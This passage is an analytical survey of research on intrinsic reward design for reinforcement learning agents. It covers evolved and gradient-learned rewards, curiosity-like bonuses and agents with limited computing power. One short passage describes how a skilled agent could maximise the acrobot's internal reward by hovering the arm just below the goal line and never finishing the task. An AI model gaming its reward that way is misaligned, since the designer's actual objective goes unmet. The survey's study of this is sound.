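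It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole advantage over a plain food reward to play. The fair comparison is with the best fitness-based reward, whose penalty the search could choose, and the best reward still did better. However, the best reward's penalties for ordinary hungry states were also larger, up to five times as large in the late-food version and up to ten times in the other. The experiment does not separate the benefit of that extra optimism from the benefit of rewarding the agent for opening boxes. Optimism alone is unlikely to be enough in the late-food version, because the agent's estimates can fall during the 10,000 steps before any food appears.

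The reward for opening boxes also has to last. If it were a shaping reward, its effect on the agent's behavior could fade as the agent learned during the first half of its life, and the agent could stop opening boxes just before opening them became useful.

### Hungry and thirsty

In an earlier experiment on the same grid, which had a clearer result, Singh and colleagues put an endless supply of food in one random corner and water in another. The agent gained 1 fitness point for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, it had a 0.1 probability of becoming thirsty again at each step. The agent lived for 75,000 steps, and the researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty.

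The winning reward was −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. After a meal it was 0.5, or 1.0 if the agent had just become thirsty. The higher amount does not encourage thirst, because thirst arrives by chance and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, so it cannot do anything to get that amount. Of the two differences, only the extra penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty while hungry affects the agent's behaviour.

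Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. Fitness was highest with a penalty of 0.04 and fell quickly on either side of that value. When the penalty was too large, agents avoided thirst but did not eat often enough. Without a penalty, agents had to learn the value of water from meals they ate later in another corner.

The pattern is also good evidence that the top reward did not win by luck, because chance would not give the thirst penalty the same sign in every reward that beat the fitness-based one.

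### Evolving the reward as a program

Trying every reward function quickly becomes impractical. Boxes has seven situations that each need a reward, and 54,000 functions allow fewer than five values per situation on average. Ten values per situation would give ten million functions, each needing many simulated lives.

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010), supervised by Andrew Barto and Lee Spector, replaced the exhaustive search with genetic programming. Genetic programming starts with a population of random programs, scores them, and makes the next generation from the better ones, typically by changing parts of a program at random or exchanging parts between two programs. In Niekum's work, each program was a reward function that took in the agent's current state and returned a number. Its score was the fitness of agents that learned from that reward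 in a range of environments.

The programs were in Push, a language designed for this kind of evolution. A Push instruction takes inputs from a stack of stored values and puts its result back on a stack. If there are too few inputs, the instruction does nothing, so a random mixture of instructions will still run. A short program might multiply the thirst variable by −0.04 and return the result as part of the reward. Longer programs can in principle compute anything a computer can.

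Niekum tested the method on the hungry-thirsty task. When the reward programs received only the agent's hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward did better than the best reward from the earlier exhaustive search. Two yes-or-no inputs give only four situations, so any such program amounts to a list of four numbers. The evolved reward did better because it could use any numbers, while the exhaustive search was limited to a few.

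When the programs also received the agent's position, the search lagged until about the tenth generation and then found a slightly better reward. The food's location varies from one life to the next, so a reward function cannot use position alone to locate it. But food and water are always in corners, and the better programs may have used this, though Niekum does not show the programs.

He also added two or four *distractors*, variables that took random whole-number values from 0 to 4. Evolution slowed relatively little, which suggests that it soon favored programs that didn't use them. The result is encouraging but fairly modest, because a random number has no lasting connection with anything in the world, so a program that relies on it only adds noise to the reward. A harder test would include variables that look useful but mislead the agent.

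### One scale from eating to play

Singh and colleagues conclude from their experiments that intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only in degree. The same search produced rewards for eating, which counted toward fitness, and for opening boxes, which did not. Nothing in the agent marked one reward as intrinsic and the other as extrinsic. No reward is at zero on their scale of distance from fitness. Even sex, which is closer to fitness than childhood play is, only predicts reproductive success.

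Their account also explains why curiosity so often depends on the animal's internal state, such as what it remembers or expects. An agent has its memory in every environment, so a reward for doing what it has not done recently can be useful almost anywhere. Singh and colleagues found such a reward in a separate foraging experiment.

How directly an activity contributes to fitness depends on which environments one averages over. Most sex produces no offspring, and sex with contraception produces almost none, yet sex remains rewarding. Opening a box also varies in how directly it contributes to fitness. It comes one step before a meal when food is always available, but in the first half of the late-food version, the meal may be thousands of steps away.

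Thirst fits the theory less well. In the 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues call the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic, though neither drinking nor opening a box directly adds fitness. An agent that opens a full box can eat on the next step, whereas an agent that drinks still has to walk to another corner. Opening a full box is therefore closer to fitness and should be the more extrinsic of the two. The labels seem to follow what the activities resemble in animals, where drinking is a bodily need and handling objects is play. Barto and colleagues later described the scale as depending on both the directness and the complexity of the link to fitness. This helps a little, but directness and complexity can rank activities differently, and then a single scale no longer gives one answer.

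Play raises a more serious difficulty. Drinking helps even an agent that never learns, because it enables the agent to eat, but opening an empty box helps only an agent that learns. If learning were switched off for the first half of the late-food version, all the box-opening in those 10,000 steps would be wasted. So the two rewards differ in whether they help through the agent's body or through its knowledge, as well as in their distance from fitness. Singh and colleagues recognise that play helps through learning, but their scale does not capture this difference. A reward for storing food months before winter, for example, can be far from fitness without having anything to do with knowledge.

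The experiments therefore support the more limited claim that one selection process can produce both kinds of reward. The two kinds may still differ in other important ways.

### Did the choice of features decide the result?

A search over reward functions can only find rewards based on features the experimenters supply. In Boxes, these were hunger and the state of the boxes. Singh and colleagues say they included the state of the boxes so that the reward could encourage playing with them. They chose the values to try after some experience with the task, and set the chance that a box closes so that running between boxes would be worthwhile. For the foraging experiment, they used two features, eating and not having done something recently, because they expected systematic exploration to help.

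The results are still informative because, although the experimenters chose what the reward could depend on, the search determined whether to reward it and by how much. The search could have ignored the boxes or penalised opening them, and it did neither. In the hungry-thirsty task, it could choose anything from a large penalty for thirst to a large reward for it, but only a narrow range produced good rewards.

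The choice of features had more influence on a second conclusion, from Singh and colleagues, that the winning reward captured what all the environments had in common, the need to open boxes, and left each agent to learn where its own boxes were. The reward functions in Boxes could not depend on location, so agents had to learn where the boxes were whichever reward won. Niekum's results give the conclusion some independent support, because his programs could use location and gained only slightly from it.

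Curiosity is also a poor name for the winning reward in Boxes. The agent receives as much for opening the same box the thousandth time as the first, though by then there is nothing left to find out. Berlyne's rats explored a place less as it grew familiar. A fixed reward for opening boxes is more like a taste for one activity, perhaps similar to a kitten's taste for pouncing. No reward in that search could have faded with familiarity, because none of the features recorded what the agent had done before.

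The other searches have the same limit. The evaluation network in Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's version of the artificial world receives only the animal's current condition and the objects currently nearest to it in each direction. The animals can therefore evolve a liking for plants or a fear of carnivores, but not a liking for whatever is new. Niekum's programs also received only the agent's current state. They could combine their inputs in any way, so with access to the agent's past, a program could in principle have built an exploration bonus.

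## How a different reward makes up for an agent's limits

A new reward can help a limited agent if the agent's particular weakness matters less for that reward, although an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will usually be bad at maximising others. A bird that cannot work out where the worms are may still know which places it has not visited lately, and if it goes to those places it will find worms. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this idea with rewards that, unlike those in Boxes, could depend on the agent's own past.

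### Six kinds of agent

In the most general sense, an agent is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and actions. A designer with limited computing power can choose only from a small set of these rules, such as planners that look at most five steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues call such a set *bounded*. The limit may lie in the agent's planning, memory, model of the world, or learning method.

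They compare six agents, which differ in how freely the designer can choose the agent's reward and its other settings.

| | Usual settings | Best feasible settings | Best settings without any limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | A | B | C |
| Best internal reward | D | E | F |

The objective reward determines all six scores. Moving right or down in the table never lowers the score, because each move only adds options to the designer's search. The gap between B and C is the loss caused by the agent's bounds. The main conjecture is that E will often score strictly higher than B, which would mean that a better reward recovers part of this loss.

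A second conjecture is that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a different reward. Sorg and colleagues write that E and F will not differ, but they must mean C and F, because their reason is that an unbounded agent can already maximise the objective reward perfectly. Sorg makes the same argument about C and F in his thesis, using different letters. In this form, the claim hardly needs to be a conjecture, because if C is already the best possible rule for acting, no change of reward can produce a better one, just as no bonus could help the gambler who planned all ten pulls.

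Finding B or E exactly is intractable, so the experiments compare A with an approximation of D. They show how a better reward helps one particular agent, but not whether better settings would have helped it as much.

### A worm in plain sight

The first experiments use the worm-hunting bird, which lives on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The objective is the average number of worms eaten per step.

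In the first version, the bird sees the worm and learns what its moves do, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. From some positions, it needs to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. If the worm is farther away than the bird can plan, every plan looks equally worthless and the bird moves at random.

The internal reward for taking action a in state s has two parts:

R(s, a) = β₁ · eaten(s) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c(s, a))

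Here eaten(s) is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c(s, a) is the number of steps since the bird last took action a in state s. The second part, the *recency feature*, is 0 if the bird walks into the same wall twice in a row, 0.5 for a move it last made two steps ago, and 0.9 for one it last made ten steps ago. The feature levels off at 1, unlike Sutton's bonus, which keeps growing.

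Sorg and colleagues searched for the best two weights separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0, the bird ignores reward, so the weights make no difference. At depth 8 or more, it can plan its way to every worm, and the objective reward is already optimal. At the depths in between, the bird collected more worms with the best internal reward than with the objective reward, and at some depths the gain was at least as large as that from planning two steps further. The benefit therefore does not simply shrink as the agent improves, because an agent has to be able to plan a little before it can use a better reward.

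### A worm the bird cannot see

The second version is the case that potential-based shaping could not help. The bird plans thoroughly but sees the worm only when standing on it. It gets stuck because it uses past counts to estimate what will follow each action in each situation, and its record of a situation does not include where it has already looked.

If the bird finds its first worm in the top corridor, it keeps going back there and never looks elsewhere, because each failure lowers its estimate of the chance of finding a worm there, but never quite to zero. A worm can't reappear in that corridor until the bird has eaten one somewhere else, so the bird never finds another.

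The table gives averages over 200 runs of 200,000 steps.

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Objective reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with the objective reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 |
| Random action | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 |
| Planner with the best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 |
| Planner that tracks its beliefs | – | – | 0.1153 |

The last agent remembers which corridors it has checked since its last meal and uses this to plan. It needs about nine steps per worm, compared with about thirteen for the bird with the best internal reward.

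Singh and colleagues ran the same comparison over lives of 10,000 steps. On average, the bird with the objective reward ate 1.09 worms, the random bird ate 60.5, and the bird with the best internal reward ate 408.7. The average of 1.09 is consistent with a bird that finds one worm by luck and then gets stuck. The bird with the best internal reward ate 0.041 worms per step, well below the rate in the longer runs, although the weights are the same. This may be because learning takes up a larger share of a short life.

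Like Sutton's bonus, the recency feature leads the agent through familiar places to reach those it has not visited recently. Here it makes the bird search the corridors in turn, because moving into a corridor it has just checked brings little reward until it has visited the others. Singh and colleagues compare this behavior to depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before backing up to try the next.

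The weight on recency is almost seven times the weight on eating. Sorg explains that the bonus has to both encourage exploring and outweigh the model's false predictions of nearby food. Eating still needs some weight, or the bird would have little reason to eat a worm when it found one.

The baseline makes this result look more dramatic than it is. The bird with the objective reward always takes the action its model rates highest and never explores on purpose, which few designers would allow. Random action is a more informative comparison, and in the longer runs the bird with the best reward got about twelve times as many worms as one acting at random. An even better baseline would be a bird that plans but moves at random one step in ten, but neither paper includes one for this task. That bird might not do much better than the stuck one, because it would need several lucky moves in a row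 to reach another corridor, and after each one it would plan its way back.

### Staying away from what the agent cannot predict

A reward based on recency suits a bird that fails to look around. A third experiment gave the bird a different limitation, and the search found a very different reward.

The worm now alternates between the two right-hand corners, and the direct path between them runs through a dark room of two squares that the bird cannot tell apart. The bird's model predicts its next position only from where it seems to be now, so it treats the side on which the bird leaves the room as random. With the objective reward, the bird keeps entering the room and coming out on the side where it went in, expecting to come out on the other side sooner or later.

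The internal reward could include a measure of how badly the model predicts each move. This measure averages the recent errors, keeping their signs, and then squares the average. In this world, one move in ten goes astray at random. A model that has learned this will sometimes predict too high and sometimes too low, so its errors roughly cancel, except around the dark room, where the model itself is wrong. The reward could also include a bonus for moves the bird had rarely made, which shrinks as 1/(n + 1) after n tries.

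The best weights were 0.267 on eating, −0.963 on prediction error and 0.047 on the bonus. Sorg likens the large penalty on prediction error to anxiety. A positive weight would have made the bird seek out whatever it predicted badly, as a curious animal might. The small bonus is there because every prediction is poor at first, and the penalty alone could stop the bird from learning its model at all.

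With this reward, the bird went the long way round and scored 0.0895 per step, against 0.0138 with the objective reward. The best possible route that avoids the room scores 0.0903. The best reward led the bird to take this detour, though an agent that kept track of its position in the dark would probably walk straight through the room.

A fourth world replaced the dark room with a fan that usually blows the bird away from the worm. The bird's model cannot represent this either, because in the model the worm's position has no effect on the bird's movement. The reward tuned for the dark room scored 0.0782 here, compared with 0.0806 for the reward tuned for the fan and 0.0335 for the objective reward. Rounding the weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 gave a reward that worked well in both worlds. This is encouraging, although the same researchers built both worlds around the same kind of modelling fault.

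The last environment is the acrobot, a standard test that was not built for the study. It simulates a two-link arm that hangs from a fixed joint and has a motor only at its elbow. The agent has to swing the tip above a line, and the objective reward is −1 for every step it takes. The agent is a Q-learner that approximates its values by dividing each angle and speed into a number of bins. The best internal reward was about h − 0.1, where h is the height of the tip. It helped at every resolution except the coarsest, and from many starting points, improving the reward helped more than choosing a better resolution. However, this reward has little to do with curiosity, because it relies on a designer's knowledge that the tip has to go up.

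### A bonus for uncertainty

The researchers chose all these features by intuition. In a second 2010 paper, Sorg, Singh and Lewis instead derived an exploration bonus from the agent's limit that the bonus was meant to overcome.

An ideal learner, called a *Bayes-optimal* agent, assigns a probability to every environment it might be in and plans for how each future observation would change those probabilities. It therefore explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, but the calculation is usually intractable. A substitute that needs less computation is to average all the possible environments into one and plan in that. This agent updates its beliefs after each step, but it plans as if it would never learn more, so it places no value on gaining information.

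The bonus for taking action a in state s makes up for this:

bonus = β₁ σ_R + β₂ √( Σ σ_T² )

σ_R is the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the reward it will get. The sum covers the variances of its beliefs about the probability of reaching each next state. These terms measure the agent's ignorance and take no account of how random the world is. If the agent knows that a coin is fair, the coin earns it no bonus.

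The justification uses Chebyshev's inequality, which says that a quantity lies more than σ/√ρ from its mean with probability at most ρ. If the agent adds a bonus of that size to its estimate of an action's value, it will very probably not underrate the action. It then tries everything that might be good, and each trial either earns a good reward or reduces the uncertainty, which shrinks the bonus. Sorg proves that, with suitable weights and high probability, the agent acts almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. The weights that worked best in practice were much smaller than the proof requires.

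He tested the bonus in Hunt the Wumpus, an old computer game. The agent explores a dark four-by-four cave that contains deep pits and a monster, the wumpus. It has one arrow, feels a breeze next to a pit, and smells a stench next to the wumpus. It gets a reward of 1 for killing the wumpus and -0.01 for nearly every other step. The cave is new each time, so the agent cannot learn from dying.

The agent averaged 0.508 per game with the variance-based bonus and 0.266 without a bonus. Two bonuses based on how often the agent had tried each action gave averages of only 0.293 and 0.291. A count cannot reflect that a breeze in one square is evidence about the squares next to it. When Sorg gave one of the count-based bonuses more weight, the agent spent most of its time on safe but useless actions, such as turning in circles.

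The variance-based bonus has a weakness too. It measures only how uncertain the agent is, so it also rewards learning facts the agent has no use for. The agent sometimes kept mapping pits after it had worked out where the wumpus was. By then, the position of another pit may have had no *value of information*, which is the expected gain from learning something before making a choice, compared with choosing without it.

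### Counting the cost of the search

None of these comparisons counts the computation needed to find the agent's reward. The bird's weights came from a search that simulated a great many other birds. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) call a gain of this kind *weak mitigation*, meaning that a better reward exists, however much computation it takes to find. *Strong mitigation* requires that the gain remain when the agent must use its own resources for the search.

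Their measure of resources is computing time per decision. Let τ be the time available and let θ stand for settings such as planning depth. Strong mitigation holds if

max 𝔼[U(actor θ with critic)] > max 𝔼[U(actor θ alone)]

where U is the objective score and each maximum covers only the settings that fit within τ. The agent without a critic may thus spend all its time on deeper planning.

The *critic* is the part of the agent that searches for reward functions. At each step, it observes the objective reward and chooses a reward function, which the *actor* uses to plan its next action. The critic is therefore a reinforcement learner whose actions are reward functions. It must balance exploring new reward functions against exploiting good ones, which is harder because the effect of a new one may take a while to show. One kind of critic keeps each reward function for a while before judging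 it. Another, a gradient method called PGRD, adjusts the reward function's weights a little at a time.

In a small foraging world, a planner with a critic did better than a plain planner only when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the plain planner did better, and at depth 11 it was optimal. A larger world used UCT, a planner that simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the moves that have turned out well. When this planner had a correct model of the world, the critic's benefit outweighed the computing time it took, up to about 8 milliseconds per decision. When the planner had to learn its model, the agents with a critic did better at every setting tested. The agents without one made a random move one step in ten, so a lack of exploration alone does not explain why they did worse.

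The critic did not always help. In a task where a taxi must collect and deliver a passenger, one kind of critic learned to choose a different reward for each situation, in effect setting subgoals. It did well when the planner had a correct model but badly when the planner was still learning one. Bratman and colleagues suspect that the planner's changing behaviour misled the critic.

The largest test was the board game Othello, which has roughly 10²⁸ positions on a standard board. The critic set a weight for a piece on each square, and the actor was a UCT planner. Each agent played 12 runs of 30,000 games against a fixed UCT opponent. At the most demanding settings, the critic nearly doubled the time per move. Even so, agents with a critic scored higher than agents without one when both took the same time per move, on both six-by-six and eight-by-eight boards.

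However, a plain UCT player carries nothing over from one game to the next, while the critic could learn about the same opponent for thousands of games. Some of the advantage may come simply from learning across games. Sorg's thesis partly addresses this doubt by showing that in Othello, a well-chosen reward also did better than a well-chosen evaluation of the positions where the planner's search stops.

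Weak mitigation may be enough for evolution. Bratman and colleagues note that a search requiring a lot of computation can be worthwhile if the agent uses the reward for long enough, and every descendant can use an inherited reward.

### Repairing the agent instead

Changing the reward leaves the agent's fault in place and adds a second fault that offsets it. A designer who knows what is wrong with the agent could fix it instead. The bird needs to remember where it has looked, and with that memory it does much better than a bird without memory does under any reward in the search. The bird in the dark room needs a better model.

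Sorg concedes the point in principle. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) uses a standard that doesn't involve a separate reward. A *bounded-optimal* agent is the best program that a given machine can run, so by definition no choice of reward can do better on that machine. But Russell and Subramanian proved bounded optimality only for very simple agents, and thought it would probably be hard to achieve when there are more programs to choose from.

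In practice, repairing the agent uses up resources. The hidden worm is a poor example of this because the repair is tiny. The bird needs to remember only which of three corridors it has checked, which takes less memory than the recency feature, which keeps a clock for every action in every state. But a planner has to consider every combination of checked and unchecked places. Three hiding places give 8 combinations, and thirty give about a billion. The number of clocks grows only in proportion to the size of the world, so the case for changing the reward gets stronger as the world gets larger.

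Sorg also argues that designers lose nothing by working through the reward. He proves that, for one family of planners, every behaviour has a reward function that produces it. A designer can give a reward of 0 for the desired action in each situation and −1 for every other action, which leaves the planner nothing to work out. But such a reward already specifies what the repaired agent would do, and finding it may take as much computation as the repair would. Sorg lists the computation needed for the reward among the things his thesis did not count.

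The reply is convincing only where the reward takes far fewer resources than repairing the agent, which is roughly what strong mitigation tests. The results support it only when time is short. Even this test leaves out the thought that people put into the features. Someone had to realise that recency would help a bird that gets stuck, and a person who understands the fault that well may also be able to fix it.

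### More capable agents

The theory implies that the benefit disappears as an agent approaches the unbounded ideal, but how limited an agent is depends on its task. Looking eight steps ahead is enough for a planner on the three-by-three grid but would be badly short-sighted in Othello. Faster computers would eliminate the gain in the small foraging world, where the critic stops being useful after a fraction of a millisecond, but would not soon do so in Othello, which has 10²⁸ positions. Most of these worlds are tiny, so the Othello result is the best evidence that the gains extend beyond toy problems, although it concerns a reward for good positions rather than one for exploring.

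Sorg and colleagues chose new weights at every planning depth, so their results do not show what happens when an agent improves and its reward stays the same. The form of the rewards gives some idea. If the bird with the hidden worm could suddenly see it, the bird would still get up to 0.989 from the recency feature for a move it last made long ago and only 0.147 for a meal, so it might well take detours on the way to the worm. The variance-based bonus would fade as the agent learned. The penalty for prediction error would also fall if the bird acquired a better model, provided it returned to the dark room often enough to discover the improvement.

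The acrobot's reward could go wrong in a worse way. The line the tip must pass is at a height of 0.5, but the agent receives positive reward at every step on which the tip is above 0.1. An agent skilled enough to hold the tip just below the line would get the most reward by never finishing the task. The Q-learner in the experiment was not skilled enough to do this.

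## Learning intrinsic rewards by gradient, by program search and with language models

Testing reward functions one at a time is slow, because each test takes at least one full simulated lifetime. If a reward function has adjustable weights, a designer can instead calculate a gradient, the direction in which a small change to all the weights would raise the objective reward fastest. Researchers have used this method to train neural networks as reward functions, including some that can keep a record of where the agent has been.

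### From reward to behaviour to objective

The internal reward affects the designer's objective only through the agent's behaviour. Let η (eta) stand for the weights of the reward function and θ (theta) for the weights of the agent's policy. The agent learns from the internal reward and changes its policy weights from θ to θ′, so θ′ depends on η. The objective return J depends on θ′. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the two effects:

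dJ/dη = dJ/dθ′ · dθ′/dη

The first factor is how much the objective return changes when the policy changes. The second is how much the learned policy changes when the reward changes.

Both factors are easiest to calculate for an agent that learns by *policy gradient*. Such an agent makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it:

θ′ = θ + α G ∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, G is the return that followed, α is the learning rate, and ∇log π(a|s) is a direction of change in the weights that makes the action more likely.

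Suppose an agent earns an objective reward of 1 by taking a key and then opening a box. It takes the key with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and, once it has the key, opens the box with probability q, so its expected objective reward is J = pq. Its only internal reward is η for taking the key, and η starts at zero. At θ = 0, p is 0.5. With a learning rate α of 0.4, the average update to θ is αηp(1 − p) = 0.1η, so dθ′/dη = 0.1, where θ′ is the updated θ. At η = 0, dJ/dθ′ = qp(1 − p) = 0.25q. Multiplying the two derivatives gives dJ/dη = 0.025q. If q is 0.4, this gradient is 0.01, which is positive, so the designer should raise η.

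If the agent never opens the box, q and the gradient are both 0, even though the agent needs the key to earn any reward. This is because the gradient measures only the value of taking the key given the agent's current behavior.

### Through a planner

In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) worked out this calculation for agents that plan. A planner turns rewards into actions by a fixed procedure, so the reward weights can serve as the policy weights it otherwise lacks. Bratman and colleagues later used their method, policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), as a critic in tests of strong mitigation.

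At each time step, the agent plans d steps ahead from its current observation o, using its model T of what follows each action:

Q_d(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′|o, a) max Q_{d−1}(o′, b)

The sum is over possible next observations o′, the maximum is over the actions b available there, and Q₀ is simply the reward R. The agent then chooses action a with a probability μ(a) proportional to e^(τQ(a)), where a large τ makes it choose the best-looking action nearly every time. The gradient of this choice with respect to the reward weights is

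∇log μ(a) = τ ( ∇Q_d(o, a) − Σ μ(b) ∇Q_d(o, b) )

This leaves the gradient of Q, which follows the same recursion as Q itself:

∇Q_d(o, a) = ∇R(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′|o, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(o′, b*)

where b* is the best action at o′. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as eating and recency, ∇R is just the list of feature values. ∇Q is then the discounted amount of each feature that the agent expects to collect if it follows its plan.

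Finally, the agent updates a running record z of its recent choices and uses it to adjust the reward:

z ← βz + ∇log μ(a)

η ← η + α r z

Here r is the objective reward, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the record of old choices decays. If a bird chooses a path because it expects more recency there than on the alternatives, and soon finds a worm, its weight on recency goes up.

Sorg and colleagues proved that the weights converge, typically to a local optimum, if the agent's model stays fixed and some technical conditions hold. Without planning, Q equals R and PGRD becomes an ordinary policy-gradient method, so planning can be seen as an addition to policy-gradient learning. In the acrobot task, an agent that planned six steps ahead did better with PGRD than one that did not plan.

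They also tested it on the worm-hunting bird, in a version where the visible worm was never more than six steps away. They tried two reward functions, one with a separate weight for each of the 135 combinations of observation and action, and one with four weights, for eating, a constant and two recency features. Over 5,000 steps, adjusting the reward helped planners that looked less than six steps ahead and made no difference to those that looked six. The 135-weight function brought every planner close to the best possible score. The four-weight function got planners that looked three to five steps ahead there sooner, but was not enough for those that looked less than three.

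In another test, the bird's model left out the walls between the corridors. Learning then took more than ten times as long, and the planners that looked furthest ahead learned slowest because they relied most on the faulty model. All of them eventually reached the best score.

PGRD improves the reward within a single agent's lifetime, whereas the earlier searches simulated many other agents. This advantage is slightly smaller than it looks, because the researchers ran many trials to choose the best α and β for each planning depth.

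### Through a learner

Most modern reinforcement learning agents change their policies by trial and error, so the reward affects them through each weight update. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) derives the gradient for this case. Its agent learns from the objective reward plus λ times a learned intrinsic reward, and makes two updates from the same stretch of experience.

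The first is an ordinary policy update on the combined return:

θ′ = θ + α ( G_obj + λG_int ) ∇log π_θ(a|s)

Only G_int, the return from the internal reward, depends on η. The second factor in the chain rule is therefore

dθ′/dη = αλ (dG_int/dη) ∇log π_θ(a|s)

The first factor is the effect of the new policy on the objective return, which strictly requires new experience with that policy. Zheng and her co-workers save an episode by reusing the old experience and correcting for the change in policy:

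dJ/dθ′ ≈ G_obj ∇π_θ′(a|s) / π_θ(a|s)

The second update multiplies the two factors and moves η a small step in the resulting direction. In effect, it raises the reward for an action if a higher reward in the previous update would have pushed the policy in a direction that increases the objective.

They tested the method on 15 Atari games, for 50 million steps per run. Agents with the learned reward scored higher than agents without it in all 15 games, and by more than 10 per cent in nine. The agents with the learned reward also beat agents with a small constant reward for staying alive in all but two games, *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*. However, the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of settings for the learned reward and reported the best, while the agents without it kept their default settings. Some of the advantage may come from this extra tuning.

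A test on five simulated robots is more convincing because it involved no separate tuning for each robot. To make the task harder, the researchers gave the objective reward only every 20 steps. The learned reward improved performance on four robots and hurt it on the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. When the researchers trained the policy on the learned reward alone, it did about as well as with both rewards on three robots, better on one and worse on one, so the learned reward must have captured much of what the task required.

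The learned reward was not curiosity, though, because in the Atari games the reward network received only the last four frames and the action, which did not show how often the agent had seen a place before. The outer gradient also covered only the effect of the next policy update. Exploration that helped only much later would have received little credit, such as getting a key before the agent had learned to open the box.

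### Rewards with a memory of the whole life

The same group's next paper, written with researchers at DeepMind, removed both restrictions. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) used a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next, as the reward function. The network received the agent's entire history of states, actions, objective rewards and episode endings. Each agent started with a random policy and learned over many episodes from the internal reward alone. The outer search trained the network to maximise the objective reward over the agent's whole lifetime.

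Computing the exact gradient would require backpropagating through thousands of policy updates, which takes too much computation. The researchers backpropagated through only five updates and trained a second recurrent network to estimate how much objective reward the agent would earn in the rest of its life. This estimate lets the gradient account for benefits that arrive after those five updates.

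They used four tasks in small grid worlds.

| Task | What varies | Episodes per life | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | The place of an invisible goal, from life to life | 200 | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then returning to it |
| Random ABC | The values of three objects, from life to life | 50 | Trying A and C, then keeping to the better one |
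| Key-Box | The values of three boxes, from life to life, and all positions, from episode to episode | 5,000 | Taking the key that opens the boxes, then exploring them |
| Non-stationary ABC | The values of A and C, which swap every 250 episodes | 1,000 | Becoming less committed to the best object shortly before a swap |

Random ABC shows why the length of the outer objective matters. The value of object A is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0, and C from 0 to 0.5. An agent that always goes to C averages 0.25 per episode, or 12.5 over its life. An agent that tries A and C once each, then keeps to the better one, averages about 19.3 over its life. The first visit to A yields nothing on average, but what the agent learns from it adds several points to its lifetime return. When the researchers trained the reward to maximise the return of each episode instead, agents did worse on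 this task, because a disappointing visit to A then counts only as a loss.

In Empty Rooms, agents learned faster with the trained reward than with the objective reward alone or with an added bonus for rarely visited states. That bonus and another that rewards prediction errors helped agents explore but kept drawing them away from the goal after they found it. The trained reward stopped encouraging exploration at that point, since every life in its training contained exactly one goal.

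The comparison favors the trained reward because an exploration bonus starts each task with no knowledge of it, whereas the reward network had already been through 200,000 updates, each averaged over 64 parallel lives with the same kind of goal. For Empty Rooms, this is roughly half a billion steps of experience, compared with at most 20,000 in one agent's life. The result shows that a reward can store knowledge about a family of tasks, but not that the trained reward would be a better bonus in an unfamiliar world.

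RL², which trains a recurrent policy across lifetimes, is a fairer comparison for the learned reward because it can store the same kind of knowledge, and it performed better. An RL² agent can already move around the grid when its life begins, while an agent with only a learned reward must first learn what its actions do.

Still, Empty Rooms is good evidence that a search for objective reward can produce something like curiosity. Sorg's birds could be rewarded for recency only because he had supplied a recency feature, and the rewards in Boxes could not depend on the past at all. In Empty Rooms, the network received a raw history and learned to reward visits to new places. When Zheng and colleagues limited the network's input to the current step, agents did much worse.

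### What carried over to other agents

A reward that depends on which states the agent reaches should remain useful when the agent's actions change. Zheng et al. tested this in Random ABC by giving their trained reward to new agents. In one group, they swapped the effects of left and right and of up and down. A second group had four additional diagonal moves. A third learned by Q-learning instead of the policy-gradient method used in training. The reward helped all three groups.

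RL² did badly with the swapped actions because its policy had learned the actions' old effects. MAML, which trains a policy's starting weights so that a few updates can adapt it to a new task, also did badly. Neither policy could be used directly with extra actions or a different learning method.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that the best reward depends on the agent's particular limits, because the agents in these tests shared an important limit. They could carry what they had learned about an object's value from one episode to the next only through slow changes to their weights, whereas the reward network kept this information between episodes. An agent with its own memory of earlier episodes would need this help less, but the tests did not include one. The tests also all used the same five-by-five room and the same three objects, so they are much stronger evidence of transfer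 between agents than of transfer between worlds.

### Looking to the end of learning

A gradient calculated over only one or five updates may favour a reward that helps early but gives poor results later. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) instead calculate how the reward affects the agent's final policy. They describe this as *bilevel optimisation*, in which the agent learns from the reward at the inner level and the outer level adjusts the reward based on the result.

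Let Δ(θ, η) be the learner's average update to its policy weights. Learning stops when Δ is zero. If the reward changes slightly, the final weights must shift so that Δ is zero again, which gives

dθ/dη = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ (∂Δ/∂η)

For example, if Δ = η − 2θ, learning stops at θ = η/2. The formula gives the slope, ½, without any record of the learner's steps. With a large network, ∂Δ/∂θ is an enormous matrix, so Gupta's group approximates the effect of its inverse without storing it. The time and memory this takes grow in proportion to the number of weights, whereas tracing the gradient back through every policy update takes more memory with each update.

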